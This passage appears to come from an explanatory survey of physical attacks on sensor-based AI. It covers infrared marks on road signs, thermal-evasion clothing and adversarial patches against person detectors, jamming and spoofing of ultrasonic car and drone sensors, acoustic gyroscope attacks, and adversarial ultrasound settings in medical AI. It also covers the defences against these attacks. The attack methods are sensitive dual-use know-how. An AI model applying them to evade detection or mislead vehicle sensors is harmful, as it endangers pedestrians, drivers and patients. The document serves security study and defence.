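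Headlights do not wash out the pattern as daylight does. Zimmer and colleagues found no significant effect from headlights at distances of 4 to 9 metres. They point out that European rules limit how much light dipped headlights may cast upwards, so a sign 2 metres above the road receives at most about 22 lux from a car 9 metres away.

### Looking for infrared marks in software

General defences against adversarial examples helped only a little. In simulations by Zimmer and colleagues, blurring the image to remove small marks reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to between 62% and 68%. Training the model on attacked images reduced it to 63%.

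The researchers then tried to detect attacks by counting shapes. A traffic sign normally contains a few simple ones, while the projected pattern adds many small patches. Their software divides the image into separate shapes and raises an alarm if there are too many. Only 2% of attacks went undetected with a stationary camera, but 25% did in a moving car, partly because distant signs are too small to divide up reliably. The researchers chose the alarm threshold using images from the same experiments, so the software may do worse on a new road.

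Kühr and colleagues instead look for the magenta fringe that infrared light leaves around the brightest area of the image on the camera they tested. Their method raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images, an excellent result for software that would have to run all day. It detected between 55% and 99% of the attacked images, depending on the test, and did worse with some smaller devices.

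The fringe depends on the chip, so each camera model would need its own version of this check. The two methods might complement each other, because a plain bright disc adds few shapes to a sign but may leave a clear fringe.

A car can also check a speed limit sign against its map. Zimmer and colleagues object that maps are often out of date, especially near construction sites, and that a car would probably brake anyway if the camera detected a much lower limit than the one on the map. The comparison would still protect against the more dangerous error of accelerating.

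### Infrared filters and their cost at night

Infrared light can't mislead a camera if a filter blocks it before it reaches the chip. Kühr and colleagues tested the same type of camera with and without such a filter. Two AI models misread every image taken without the filter but correctly read every image taken with it, with an average confidence of about 93%. No software defence in these studies worked nearly as well, and the filter works regardless of the AI model.

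It does nothing for a thermal camera, which needs the much longer wavelengths that the attacker's heat lamp emits.

At night, a filter removes light that the camera could otherwise use, so the image becomes darker or noisier, and a detector may miss a lane marking or a pedestrian it would have found. Zimmer and colleagues consider filters impractical for this reason. They add that fitting them to existing cars would be expensive because each car has several cameras. They also tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the signs, but it made the signs harder to recognise in ordinary light.

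A movable filter would let the camera use infrared light in the dark, but it would also leave the camera exposed then, when these attacks work best. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) examines security cameras with this kind of filter.

A carmaker could instead put a permanent filter on the camera that reads signs and leave another camera unfiltered for night vision. Traffic signs reflect headlights strongly, so a filtered camera should still read them in the dark. The car would need cameras with overlapping views, which many cars already have.

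It is still unclear how much a filter would reduce safety. Neither Zimmer and colleagues nor Kühr and colleagues measured how many more pedestrians or lane markings a detector misses at night with a filter in place. The effect probably depends on the car's lights. Halogen headlights emit a great deal of near-infrared light, while white LED headlights emit very little, so a filter may reduce safety much less than the objection suggests in a car with LED headlights and no infrared lamps. A fairly inexpensive way to find out would be to drive at night with two cameras that are identical except for the filter.

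## How can people and equipment hide from thermal and night-vision surveillance?

People usually stand out in a thermal surveillance image because they are warmer than their background. Someone avoiding detection can try to block that warmth, or can change its pattern so that the AI model no longer recognises a person. Researchers have changed the pattern with clothes that look ordinary to passers-by. Unlike the lamps that disrupt a thermal camera's contrast or calibration, these clothes mislead only the model.

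### What a person detector relies on

A person in a thermal image is a grey shape with little texture. The face and hands are usually brighter than the coat. During training, a detector learns which combinations of edges and warm areas tend to belong to people. It then reports a person only when its confidence score for that detection is above a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and an intruder in an ordinary coat scores 0.93. If cool patches on the coat lower the score to 0.55, the software raises no alarm, although a guard looking at the same image would probably notice the intruder at once.

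Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, examined how cold patches affect a detector using Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a model. Without the patches, the person's torso had the most influence. When the person wore them, the highlighted area became faint and spread out. This fits the idea that the patches break up the continuous warm shape the detector relies on.

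The patches can go inside a coat. A thermal camera records only the fabric's outer surface, but that surface stays cooler wherever insulation or a cold patch lies underneath, so the pattern appears in the thermal image but is not visible in daylight.

### Blocking heat or arranging it

The total heat radiation from a surface rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins. If a person and the background have similar emissivity, the person's extra radiation is

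contrast = (surface temperature / background temperature)⁴ − 1

A surface at 33 °C radiates about 37% more than a 10 °C wall behind it, while an insulating cloak with an outer surface at 15 °C radiates only about 7% more. The cloak has to stay close to the temperature of whatever is behind it. If it is much colder than the ground, it appears as a dark human shape instead of a bright one.

The wearer also gives off heat, roughly 100 watts for an adult at rest and considerably more for one who is walking. If the cloak traps this heat, the wearer gets hot and the fabric slowly warms up, and warm breath still escapes.

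Engineers from the United States and Denmark have built a three-dimensional cloak that uses an aluminium lattice to steer heat around an object, according to 2plus2.ua's *Невидимість стала ближчою* (2026). It hid objects between a hot and a cold area from a thermal camera. But it works only with outside sources of heat, so it could not hide a person, who gives off heat.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence, in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, that arranging heat works better against AI than blocking it. They made one garment with a calculated pattern of insulated squares, one with a random pattern and one with insulation all over. The calculated pattern lowered an AI detector's average precision by 64.6%, the random pattern by 28.3%, full insulation by 22.8% and ordinary clothing by 4.0%.

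The fully insulated garment blocked the most heat but was the least effective of the three. A plausible reason is that the wearer still looked like a person, with a warm head above an evenly dark body. Detectors learn from many images of people in thick coats, so they can recognise that shape.

### From a board of bulbs to a coat

The 2021 board of light bulbs had to face the camera, so it could protect a person only from the front. The 2022 clothing removed this limit by repeating its pattern all the way round. Five volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 metres from a camera, and the clothing worked least well from the side, where less of the pattern was in view. In a separate test with the wearer facing the camera, the detector missed the wearer in more than 80% of frames at up to 7 metres, but its performance recovered quickly at greater distances.

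But the insulation was on the outside, so the garment looked odd. It also took seven people 15 days to make, according to a later study by the same group.

Both designs were white-box attacks. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *HOTCOLD Block*, avoided this with warming and cooling patches that a person can wear. As with the infrared patterns on traffic signs, software searches for a layout using only the detector's confidence scores. To make the layout work in more than one image, the software can minimise an average:

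average confidence = sum of the person's scores in all simulated images / number of images

The simulated images vary the person's size and position, and may add creases in the clothing. The search often takes hundreds of queries. Few intruders could query a guarded site's own detector, so most would have to calculate the pattern using another model.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) extended the method to the side and back of the body in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*. The detector missed the person more than 80% of the time in 21 of the 28 combinations of distance and angle they tested. The lowest miss rate was 40.8%.

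In simulation, the calculated layout had a success rate of 49.2%, while the same number of randomly placed patches reached 44.6%. Much of the effect may therefore come from putting any strong hot and cold areas on a person, rather than from calculating the layout.

*Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested simple cold shapes. In physical trials, the average success rate was 61.1% for lines, 61.2% for a triangle and 96.2% for an ellipse. But the thermal camera had only 160 × 120 pixels, a sixteenth as many as the one in the 2022 clothing study, so the results are a poor guide to how well the shapes would work against better surveillance cameras.

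They also tested the shapes on vehicles, but only in simulation. A shape that hides people well may work poorly on vehicles. The ellipse hid people from six detectors 92.5% of the time on average but hid vehicles only 50.4% of the time, while the triangle hid vehicles 82.2% of the time.

### What "universal" means in the 2026 patch

Most earlier patch layouts suited only one person, pose or scene. In March 2026, Hu, Guo and colleagues presented a cold-patch pattern that different people could wear without recalculating it. They describe it as the first universal physical attack on thermal pedestrian detectors.

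Their overall success rate of 92.59% comes from physical trials against one detector, YOLOv3, with 232 images taken at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres. Success was 100% up to 6 metres and 85.29% at 8.4 metres. The average of the rates at each distance, weighted by the number of images, is about 95%, which does not quite match the overall figure.

The researchers ran the tests with nine detectors and five datasets digitally, and calculated a separate pattern for each combination. Average success ranged from 52.59% to 77.90%, depending on the dataset. "Universal" therefore means that one pattern can work for many people, not that it defeats every detector.

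The pattern calculated for YOLOv3 also deceived Faster R-CNN in 60.20% of cases, but DETR in only 14.30%. DETR is a transformer, a type of model that relates each part of an image to all the others, so breaking up the torso may affect it less.

YOLOv3 missed 62.42% of people in the main digital test, a much lower rate than in the physical trials. The bulbs, by contrast, lost about half their effect when the researchers built them. The physical trials probably covered far fewer people and scenes, which may have made the attack easier. The researchers put the patches in a transparent raincoat to make them visible. They say opaque clothing could hide the patches, but thicker fabric might also blur the pattern.

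### An ordinary-looking coat

The newest of these studies, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), returned to insulation. The researchers used a 3D model of a clothed body to plan the pattern, then fixed the insulation inside an ordinary coat. Eight volunteers turned on the spot in front of the camera, and the detector, YOLOv9, missed them in 80.11% of images indoors and 76.85% outdoors. Planning the pattern clearly mattered here, because with randomly placed insulation the rates were only 26.53% and 23.03%.

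The coat still worked after five hours, and fog made little difference. When a standing wearer crossed their arms, the success rate fell from 81.06% to 60.79% because the arms covered part of the pattern. The coat also works less well above about 30 °C, when the insulated areas are nearly as warm as the rest of the coat.

The table compares the physical trials. A dash means that the description of the trial gives no figure.

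| Study | Distance | Angles | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2021: bulbs | 3–15 m | Up to 45° either side | "Several" | Average precision down 34.48% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2022: clothing | 3, 5 and 7 m | Full turn | 5 | Average precision down 64.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2023: warm and cold patches | 3.8–8.6 m | Front to back | – | 40.8–100% missed |
| Tiliwalidi and colleagues, 2024: cold shapes | 2–6 m | – | – | 61.1–96.2% missed, by single shape |
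| Hu and colleagues, 2026: universal patch | 4.8–8.4 m | – | – | 92.59% missed |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026: coat | 3, 5 and 7 m | Full turn | 8 | 76.85–80.11% missed |

The drop in average precision and the share of people missed are different measures, so the rows do not form a ranking.

The short distances matter more because fixed thermal cameras often watch for people much further away, where a pattern on clothing becomes too small to record. If a camera has a 45-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1 centimetre at 8 metres and 12 centimetres at 100 metres. A person 100 metres away is then about 14 pixels tall, and neighbouring warm and cold patches blend together. A longer lens would preserve the pattern at a greater distance but also give the detector a clearer image of the person.

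### Can training make the detector recognise the pattern?

Adversarial training, which means training a detector on attacked images, has had mixed results. In simulation, it cut the success rate of the 2023 patches from 49.2% to 14.9%. It cut the universal patch's success rate from 86.21% to 28.16%, but the rate rose to 36.89% when the attackers recalculated the pattern for the retrained model.

However, it lowered the 2026 coat's success rate only from 86.38% to 75.10%. That was the best result among nine defences, which also included smoothing the image and hiding random parts of it. The best of five defences against the 2022 clothing raised the detector's average precision only from 12.3% to 36.8%.

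The mix of training images may explain some of the difference. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues used one attacked image for every nine ordinary ones, because a larger share of attacked images lowered average precision on ordinary images by more than 10%. For the universal patch, Hu and colleagues mixed attacked and ordinary images at a ratio of 5 to 1. Their defence results don't include the effect on ordinary images, so it is hard to know whether the stronger protection is worth having. All of these defence tests were digital.

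Switching to a transformer-based detector gives some protection, but an attacker can plan for it. A coat designed to fool only YOLOv9 hid its wearer from DINO, a transformer, in 18.55% of physical tests. A coat designed to fool three detectors at once, including a different transformer, hid its wearer from DINO in 57.29%.

A site can also lower its alarm threshold. In the 2023 trials, the detector sometimes missed the person in every image but still had an average precision above 50%. Average precision can include boxes with low scores, so the detector had probably marked many of the people without enough confidence to report them. With a lower threshold, it would report some of them, but it would also raise more false alarms. Those may be acceptable at a fence where hardly anyone should be walking at night, but much less so in a busy station.

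### Night cameras with their own lamps

A near-infrared camera records how strongly clothing reflects the light from its lamps, not body heat, so cold patches and insulation do little against it. Two coats that are both black in daylight may look quite different on this camera, because some dyes absorb visible light but reflect near-infrared. Printed colours and patterns often fade in its images, so the detector has less detail to work with.

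The camera's lamps usually sit right beside its lens, so an attacker can exploit retroreflective material, such as the strips on a safety vest. This material sends light back towards its source, so it looks very bright to the camera but fairly dull to a passer-by who is not next to the lamps. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* used reflective tape and plastic insulating tape to put a pattern on clothing that misled a person detector. The pattern needs no battery because the camera's lamps light it.

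Face recognition is open to a different attack. The software converts a face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists:

match if difference between the two lists < threshold

Infrared light on the face can change the numbers a face recognition system uses to represent it, without any visible change. To avoid recognition, a person only has to make these numbers differ from their stored ones by more than a threshold. Impersonating someone is harder because the numbers have to move closer to that person's. In their bulb study, Zhu and colleagues describe a 2018 attack in which Zhou and colleagues hid an infrared diode under a hat to mislead face recognition.

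The movable filter on many security cameras does not block this light at night, so the guard's screen shows it clearly. A bright glow on a face may defeat the software but attract the guard's attention.

### Cloaks and decoys in Ukraine

The clearest reporting on thermal concealment outside laboratories is about hiding from human drone operators. Ukrainian volunteers make cloaks that trap most of a soldier's body heat, according to *Capas antidrones ayudan a hacer "invisibles" a los soldados ucranianos* (2026), an EFE news agency report published by Cooperativa.cl. Russian drones with thermal and ordinary cameras hover over a zone several kilometres deep on both sides of the front. Soldiers may have to walk through it for hours or days to reach their positions.

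The report says the cloaks save lives, which is plausible because even a modest loss of contrast could make a person hard to find on a small, moving video image. But the report gives no measured detection rates, and it describes human operators searching the images, so it is not evidence that the cloaks deceive AI.

Patterned clothing has almost the opposite strengths. In both of their clothing studies, Zhu and colleagues marked the people in the images by hand, including those the detector missed. They knew where to look, so their task was easier than a drone operator's. But anyone who notices a strange patchwork with a warm head and legs will probably recognize it as a person.

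In visible light, zebra-like stripes on some Russian military vehicles may confuse Ukrainian drones, as Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks*. The stripes make a truck easier for people to spot, so they make sense mainly as a defence against AI. Experts told Chapple that any vivid pattern would work only for a short time, presumably because developers can add photographs of it to the training data. Retraining helps much less against a good heat cloak, because the thermal image may contain too little contrast for any model to use.

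Heated decoys give the enemy a false target instead of hiding a real one. A dummy tank at the same temperature as the field around it is unconvincing in a thermal image, so its makers can add heat where a real tank would have a warm engine. A human operator who watches the decoy for a while may notice that it never moves or cools down. A model that judges one image at a time can't detect this, but it may reject a decoy that deceives an operator if the heat pattern differs from those in its training data.

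### Guarded sites and the case for privacy

Clothing that hides people is a security problem for a power station or a border post. The 2022 garment cost less than $50 to make. A guard who relies on the software may not be looking at the screen when someone walks past.

An intruder has to stay undetected for the whole approach, though, and the clothing studies count single images. If a coat worked in 80% of images and each result were independent, the chance of avoiding detection in ten images in a row would be

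0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. Consecutive images are similar, so the real chance is probably higher. It would fall again if a second camera with a different detector covered the same ground. A basic alarm for any moving warm object would also help, because it does not need to recognise a person, although foxes and deer would set it off too.

The privacy argument for clothing that confuses detection software is that people cannot leave their faces or body heat behind, so cameras can follow them to a protest or a clinic without their consent. Automatic detection makes it easy to do this to everyone. On this view, such clothing restores some of the anonymity people had when a guard had to watch each screen.

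This argument is much stronger for face recognition than for thermal detection. A thermal image usually shows that someone is there but not who it is. Thermal detection can also help rescuers find a lost walker. It becomes more intrusive when software follows one person from camera to camera, or when a drone tracks people through a crowd at night.

Clothing with adversarial patterns is also a weak form of privacy protection, because it works only against some models and only for people who know about it and are willing to wear it. Rules on where cameras may operate and how long their owners may keep recordings would protect everyone. Supporters of the clothing can reply that such rules are of little use where the government itself conducts the surveillance.

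A coat that hides someone from a security camera at a protest might also endanger them when they cross the road on the way home, because a car that uses a thermal camera to brake for pedestrians might not detect them.

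## How can ultrasonic distance sensors on vehicles be misled?

An ultrasonic distance sensor in a car's bumper reports the distance to whatever returns the first loud enough echo. An attacker can drown out that echo with noise, send a false echo that arrives earlier, or cover the obstacle with material that reflects almost no sound. Researchers demonstrated all three attacks in 2016. A car can do only limited harm at parking speed, but some small drones have used the same kind of sensor to keep clear of the ground.

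### From a burst of sound to a distance

Yan, Xu and Liu (2016), in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how a parking sensor makes one measurement:

1. **Burst.** A membrane vibrates for about 300 microseconds (millionths of a second) and sends out ultrasound.
2. **Listening window.** The membrane needs roughly another 700 microseconds to stop ringing before it can pick up an echo. An echo from 2 metres away, about the furthest that matters for parking, arrives 11.7 milliseconds after the burst.
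3. **Threshold.** The electronics ignore any sound quieter than a set level.
4. **First echo.** The first sound above the threshold counts as the echo, and the sensor converts its delay into a distance. Later echoes make no difference.

The sensor keeps ringing for about a millisecond after it sends a pulse, which masks any echo that returns in that time. Sound travels about 34 centimetres in a millisecond and must reach the obstacle and return, so the sensor has a blind zone of about 17 centimetres in which it cannot measure obstacles.

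Steady noise can cause two opposite errors, depending on how the sensor sets its detection threshold. If the threshold is fixed, the noise exceeds it as soon as the sensor stops ringing from its own pulse, and the sensor reports an obstacle almost touching the bumper. Other sensors raise the threshold to suppress steady noise. The real echo then falls below the threshold, and the sensor reports a clear path.

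A false echo can mislead an ultrasonic sensor because the sensor accepts the first echo to arrive without verifying it (Lou, Yan and colleagues, *SoundFence*, 2021). If a wall is 1.5 metres away, its echo arrives after 8.7 milliseconds. A false pulse that arrives after 3 milliseconds makes the wall appear only about half a metre away. To make the wall seem further away, the attacker would also have to suppress the real echo, which would otherwise arrive first.

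A single pulse sent at random would usually miss the window. If a car sends a burst every 100 milliseconds, the window is open for less than 12% of the time, and many cars also vary the interval. Yan and colleagues therefore sent frequent pulses, which made it likely that one would arrive within the window but gave unstable readings.

The simplest method is to cover an object with sound-absorbing material, because this weakens the echo and the sensor ignores echoes below a threshold. This can also happen by accident. Yan and colleagues note that parking sensors detect a person in a fur coat only at a shorter distance than usual.

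### Four cars in 2016

Yan, Xu and Liu presented their results at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2016. They tested eight stand-alone sensors and then four cars, which their slides identify as an Audi Q3, a Volkswagen Tiguan, a Ford Fiesta and a Tesla Model S. In every jamming test, the sensors detected a real obstacle until the noise started.

| Target | Distance to the source of the noise | Result |
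|---|---|---|
| Eight stand-alone sensors | – | An obstacle within 10 cm, or none at all |
| Parking aids of the Audi, Volkswagen and Ford | – | No obstacle and no warning |
| Parking aid of the Tesla | Up to 10 m | No obstacle and no warning |
| Tesla driving itself into or out of a parking space | 20 cm to 1 m | The car hit the obstacle |

All four cars failed in the more dangerous way. Yan and colleagues think this is because carmakers designed the sensors to suppress noise, which makes sense in normal use, since drivers wouldn't want a car that stopped whenever a lorry's brakes hissed. In their slides, they also ask which reading a jammed sensor should give. If the reading makes the car stop, anyone with a source of ultrasound can immobilise it, but if the car carries on, it may hit someone.

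The last row matters most because the Tesla was moving by itself. Its Summon feature let the driver stand outside while the car parked. In one demonstration, the car ran into the jamming device and broke it.

Yan and colleagues say a stronger signal extended the attack's range from 20 centimetres to 1 metre, which is close enough for the attacker's equipment to be an obstacle itself. They do not explain why a similar signal reached 10 metres in the test of the parking aid.

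False echoes gave the attackers much less control. In most cases the readings jumped around, though some attempts made them swing steadily between near and far. The display could also show an obstacle when nothing was in range. A false obstacle could stop a car from parking, but it is hard to see how attackers could use such erratic readings to steer a car into something.

Foam hid both a person and a car from the sensors. Lou and colleagues later placed a blanket about 20 centimetres from three sensor models. It absorbed the pulses of two but failed against the third, perhaps because it was weatherproof. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies and Impact on Traffic* (2024) reports that Lim, Keoh and Thing also hid an obstacle with acoustic foam, and separately covered the sensor itself, in *Autonomous Vehicle Ultrasonic Sensor Vulnerability and Impact Assessment*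 (2017).

In theory, an attacker could also cancel an echo by playing an inverted copy of its sound wave, as noise-cancelling headphones do. Yan and colleagues had some success in early trials. But the wavelength is only about 8.5 millimetres, so if the car, the obstacle or the attacker's equipment moves by a few millimetres, the two sounds no longer cancel.

Tesla replied that the attacks could not be reproduced outside the laboratory, according to the security company Sophos' *Tesla Model S's autopilot can be blinded with off-the-shelf hardware* (2016). This is a weak response to the ultrasonic results, because the researchers had jammed a real Model S outdoors. Tesla's reply is more convincing against the claim that someone could easily jam a stranger's car, which the tests did not show.

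### Telling a real echo from a false one

Two years later, a team with some of the same members, Xu, Yan and colleagues, published a fuller study, *Analyzing and Enhancing the Security of Ultrasonic Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They again jammed a Tesla Model S. According to Modas and colleagues, the study also presented an "adaptive" attack that picks up the sensor's pulses, suppresses the real echoes and adjusts its own timing. This attack can make a false obstacle appear at any distance within the sensor's range, but the obstacle must be stationary.

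Xu and colleagues proposed two defences. One changes the emitted pulse with each measurement and accepts only echoes that match, much like the LiDAR fingerprints that manufacturers use against false laser pulses. Lou and colleagues object that many commercial ultrasonic sensors cannot change the frequency or strength of their pulses, so carmakers would need more specialised parts.

The other defence compares when the echo arrives at several receivers, which most cars already have along the bumper. Suppose one sensor sends a burst and a second sensor, half a metre to the side, also picks up the echo. A post stands 1 metre straight ahead of the first sensor. The sound travels 2 metres to the post and back to the first sensor, but about 2.12 metres to reach the second, where it arrives 0.34 milliseconds later. If the sound comes from an attacker 5 metres straight ahead instead, the gap is only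 0.07 milliseconds. Better timing won't help the attacker, because the gap depends on where the sound comes from. The attacker could produce the right gap by putting the transmitter where the false obstacle is supposed to be, but then there would be a real object in that place.

SoundFence, the defence that Lou and colleagues developed, randomly changes the time between the sensor's bursts and needs no new hardware. If the sensor fires 2 milliseconds later than an attacker expects, the false pulse arrives 2 milliseconds too early in the measurement, and the reading drops by about 34 centimetres. The reading for a real wall stays the same. SoundFence also analyses the fainter echoes that accompany a real echo. It detected more than 95% of abnormal readings with very few false alarms. But the researchers worked mainly with a cheap general-purpose sensor, so a carmaker would still have to test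 the method on its own sensors.

In *Physical Fingerprinting of Ultrasonic Sensors and Applications to Sensor Security*, Cheek, Khuttan and colleagues propose identifying each sensor by small physical differences in its hardware. An attacker would then have to imitate that particular sensor, not just its model.

All of these checks target false signals, so they cannot recover an echo that noise has drowned out or foam has absorbed. A car can recognise loud noise and stop using the sensor, but foam produces no signal that it could recognise.

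### A steady tone makes a drone climb

In *Spoofing Attack on Ultrasonic Distance Sensors Using a Continuous Signal*, Gluck, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) created false readings without having to time their signal. A steady tone caused a brief spike in the receiver's amplifier, which the sensor registered as an echo. A louder tone made the spike come earlier, which shortened the measured distance. The method worked on 10 of the 11 sensor models tested, although on four of them it was inconsistent or worked only within narrow limits.

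The researchers then tried the tone on a DJI Mavic Pro, a popular drone with an ultrasonic sensor on its underside. When the tone began, the hovering drone measured a smaller distance to the ground and climbed until the reading returned to its earlier value. In another test, the operator told the drone to descend towards the transmitter, and it stopped in mid-air. The researchers ended the test to avoid damaging the drone, but they expected that it would have started its landing procedure above the ground if the operator had kept holding the control.

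The attack worked from about 3 metres, and from 9 metres with nine times the power. This fits sound intensity falling with the square of the distance, so reaching 30 metres would take about a hundred times the original power, even if the air absorbed no sound.

Gluck and colleagues suggest that guards could use the same effect to keep unauthorised drones from landing on a sensitive building. They also suggest that drone makers compare the height reading with the accelerometer, which measures changes in motion. If the height reading suddenly drops but the accelerometer has registered no movement, the reading may be wrong. This check would sometimes raise a false alarm, because a drone's height reading also drops suddenly when it flies over a parked van.

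### Sound can also disturb sensors that do not measure it

A gyroscope chip measures rotation with a tiny vibrating mass. When the chip turns, the mass accelerates sideways:

sideways acceleration = 2 × speed of the mass × rate of rotation

The electronics calculate rotation from the mass's sideways movement. Loud sound at the mass's resonant frequency can also move it sideways, so the chip registers rotation even though the chip is still.

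This is especially dangerous for a drone, which cannot stay level without constant corrections. According to the review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, PX4, a widely used open-source flight control program, makes these corrections about 400 times a second. If the gyroscope wrongly registers a tilt to the left, the motors tilt the drone to the right. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which loud sound corrupted a drone's gyroscope data and made it crash.

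Cars also use gyroscopes for electronic stability control, which compares the car's rotation with the driver's steering and brakes individual wheels if the car starts to skid. *ESP Spoofing*, by Hong and colleagues, studies how sound could mislead this gyroscope.

Many cameras also contain a gyroscope, which lets the stabiliser move the lens or image chip to compensate for shaking. Sound can make the gyroscope register a false rotation, so the stabiliser compensates for movement that never happened and blurs the image. In 2021, researchers used this method, called Poltergeist, to mislead object detectors. Bisson (2021) reported on IBM's Security Intelligence site that they succeeded every time they tried to hide people, cars, trucks, buses, traffic lights and stop signs. Changing the label a detector gave an object was less reliable and depended on the object.

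Those successes were missed detections, not crashes. Software can also measure heavy blur fairly easily, and a car could slow down when its camera image becomes unusable. Cameras without a moving stabiliser should avoid this problem, though their images may be blurrier on rough roads.

### How much harm could this do?

A car moving at 5 km/h takes about 1.4 seconds to cover the 2 metres in which a parking sensor is useful. At 50 km/h it takes 0.14 seconds, which is far too little time to brake. *Autonomous Driving Security* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that ultrasonic sensors therefore suit coarse, slow tasks such as reversing aids. A collision at 5 km/h has a hundredth of the energy of one at 50 km/h and usually results in a dented bumper, but a slowly reversing car can still kill a small child.

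Lou and colleagues warn that a false obstacle could make a car stop suddenly on a busy road. This seems unlikely given the short range of ultrasonic sensors, unless the car's software lets them trigger braking at speed. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies and Impact on Traffic* raises the more plausible concern that a car with a misled blind-spot sensor could hit another vehicle while changing lanes.

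The Tesla results now apply mostly to older Teslas. The 2016 Model S had 12 ultrasonic sensors, but Tesla began leaving them out of new cars in October 2022 and now estimates short distances from camera images. Ultrasonic sensors remain common on new cars from other manufacturers, including Volkswagen, BMW and Ford, mainly for parking warnings and automatic parking. Whether a particular car has them depends on its model and price.

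It is much less clear how newer cars would respond to an attack, because the tests on production cars are eight to ten years old and many automatic parking systems now use cameras as well. A camera might detect a pedestrian whose echo is lost in noise, but the car's response would depend on how its software resolves the disagreement between the sensors. Researchers have also paid more attention to other sensors. *Survey of navigational perception sensors' security in autonomous vehicles* (Solanki, Al Amiri and colleagues, 2025) still includes ultrasonic sensors, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues do not list them among the main sensors they cover.

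Small robots and drones may be worse affected, because cheap ones often have few other ways to measure short distances. But the drone evidence is getting old. The Mavic Pro went on sale in 2016, and many of DJI's later models measure their height with downward-facing cameras and infrared light, which a loud ultrasonic tone would not affect in the same way.

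## What can go wrong when AI reads medical ultrasound and other medical sensors?

An attacker would gain little by sending false echoes to a medical ultrasound scanner. Air absorbs the scanner's high-frequency sound within a few centimetres, and the skin reflects almost all of what is left, which is why staff put gel between the probe and the patient. Changing the scanner's settings or the stored image is much easier, so the likely attackers are people who work with the scans, people who would profit from a false diagnosis, and intruders on the hospital network.

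### From the probe to the diagnosis

| Step | What happens | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A sonographer, doctor or nurse positions the probe and chooses which images to save | The operator, by leaving out a lump or saving a misleading view |
| Echo | The probe sends sound into the body and records the echoes | Someone at the bedside or with access to the probe |
| Image reconstruction | The scanner turns the echoes into a grey-scale image | Staff or service technicians who can change settings, or malware |
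| Storage and network | The scanner sends the image to the hospital's archive | A network intruder, an IT worker or a supplier |
| AI model | Software outlines or classifies what the image contains | Anyone who can submit altered images or change the software |
| Clinician | A doctor weighs the AI result against the image and the patient's history | A doctor who wants to justify unnecessary treatment |

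The number of people who check a scan depends on where it takes place. In a radiology department, a sonographer usually performs the scan and a radiologist reads it later. At the bedside, the clinician who holds the probe typically interprets the image on the spot (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*). A second person may never check the result, but an intruder also has very little time to alter the image before the clinician makes a decision.

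Kumar and Blaivas describe a study of 649 thyroid nodules at Duke University in which an AI tool and the radiologists each had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.70. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous nodule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.76 and reduced recommendations for needle biopsies by 17% without missing more cancers. A radiologist can therefore catch some false AI results. But at these scores, radiologists and AI will often disagree even without an attack, so disagreement is only a weak sign of one.

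### How a display setting can change a diagnosis

The echoes that reach an ultrasound probe vary enormously in strength. Engineers compare them in decibels, where every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude. An echo 45 decibels below the maximum has less than a hundredth of the strongest echo's amplitude. To fit such differences into 256 levels of grey, the scanner can use

grey level = 255 × (1 − decibels below the maximum / display range)

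With a display range of 60 decibels, the echo at 45 decibels below the maximum appears at

255 × (1 − 45 / 60) ≈ 64

If someone reduces the range to 50 decibels, the same echo appears at

255 × (1 − 45 / 50) ≈ 26

The tissue now looks much darker, although it has not changed. The brightness of a stronger echo, 20 decibels below the maximum, falls only from 170 to 153, so the contrast between it and the tissue increases. Anything more than 50 decibels below the maximum turns black. Clinicians often adjust this setting to get a clearer picture, so a change to it would not look suspicious.

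Another setting makes up for the sound that tissue absorbs. Echoes from deep in the body are weaker, so the scanner amplifies them more:

extra amplification = absorption coefficient × frequency × distance travelled

Suppose the scanner operates at 2.5 megahertz and someone raises the coefficient by 0.1 decibels per centimetre per megahertz. An echo from 10 centimetres deep has travelled 20 centimetres, so it gains 0.1 × 2.5 × 20 = 5 decibels, which makes it about 21 grey levels brighter on a 60-decibel display. An echo from 2 centimetres deep gains only about 4 levels. This matters for diagnosing fatty liver disease, because a fatty liver usually looks bright near the probe and fades quickly with depth.

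*Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification* (Byra, Styczynski and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-box attack that changes the settings used to build an ultrasound image from raw echo data. The data came from 33 patients diagnosed by biopsy. Software repeatedly adjusted the absorption coefficient and the upper and lower limits of the display range, rebuilt the image, and moved the settings in whichever direction made the model's answer worse.

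The model had classified 27 of the 33 cases correctly, and the attack reversed 13 of those, a success rate of 48%. In one published example, the attack changed the display limits by only 1.5 and 0.5 decibels and the coefficient by about a sixth.

With only 27 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 31% and 66%. The model was also a fairly easy target. About 65% of the patients had fatty liver disease, so a program that always gave that diagnosis would have been right in about 21 cases. The model's training data included images from the same 33-patient dataset at the original settings, which may have made it unusually dependent on those settings.

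A person could not carry out this search by turning a knob during a scan. The attacker would need software with access to the raw echoes and the model's outputs, and someone with that much access could probably alter the finished image instead. Accidental errors are more worrying. Byra and colleagues point out that ordinary changes to a scanner's settings might cause the same errors, though they did not measure how often this happens. Kumar and Blaivas report that models often lose several percentage points of AUC on images from handheld devices or another manufacturer's scanners, which suggests that the problem is real.

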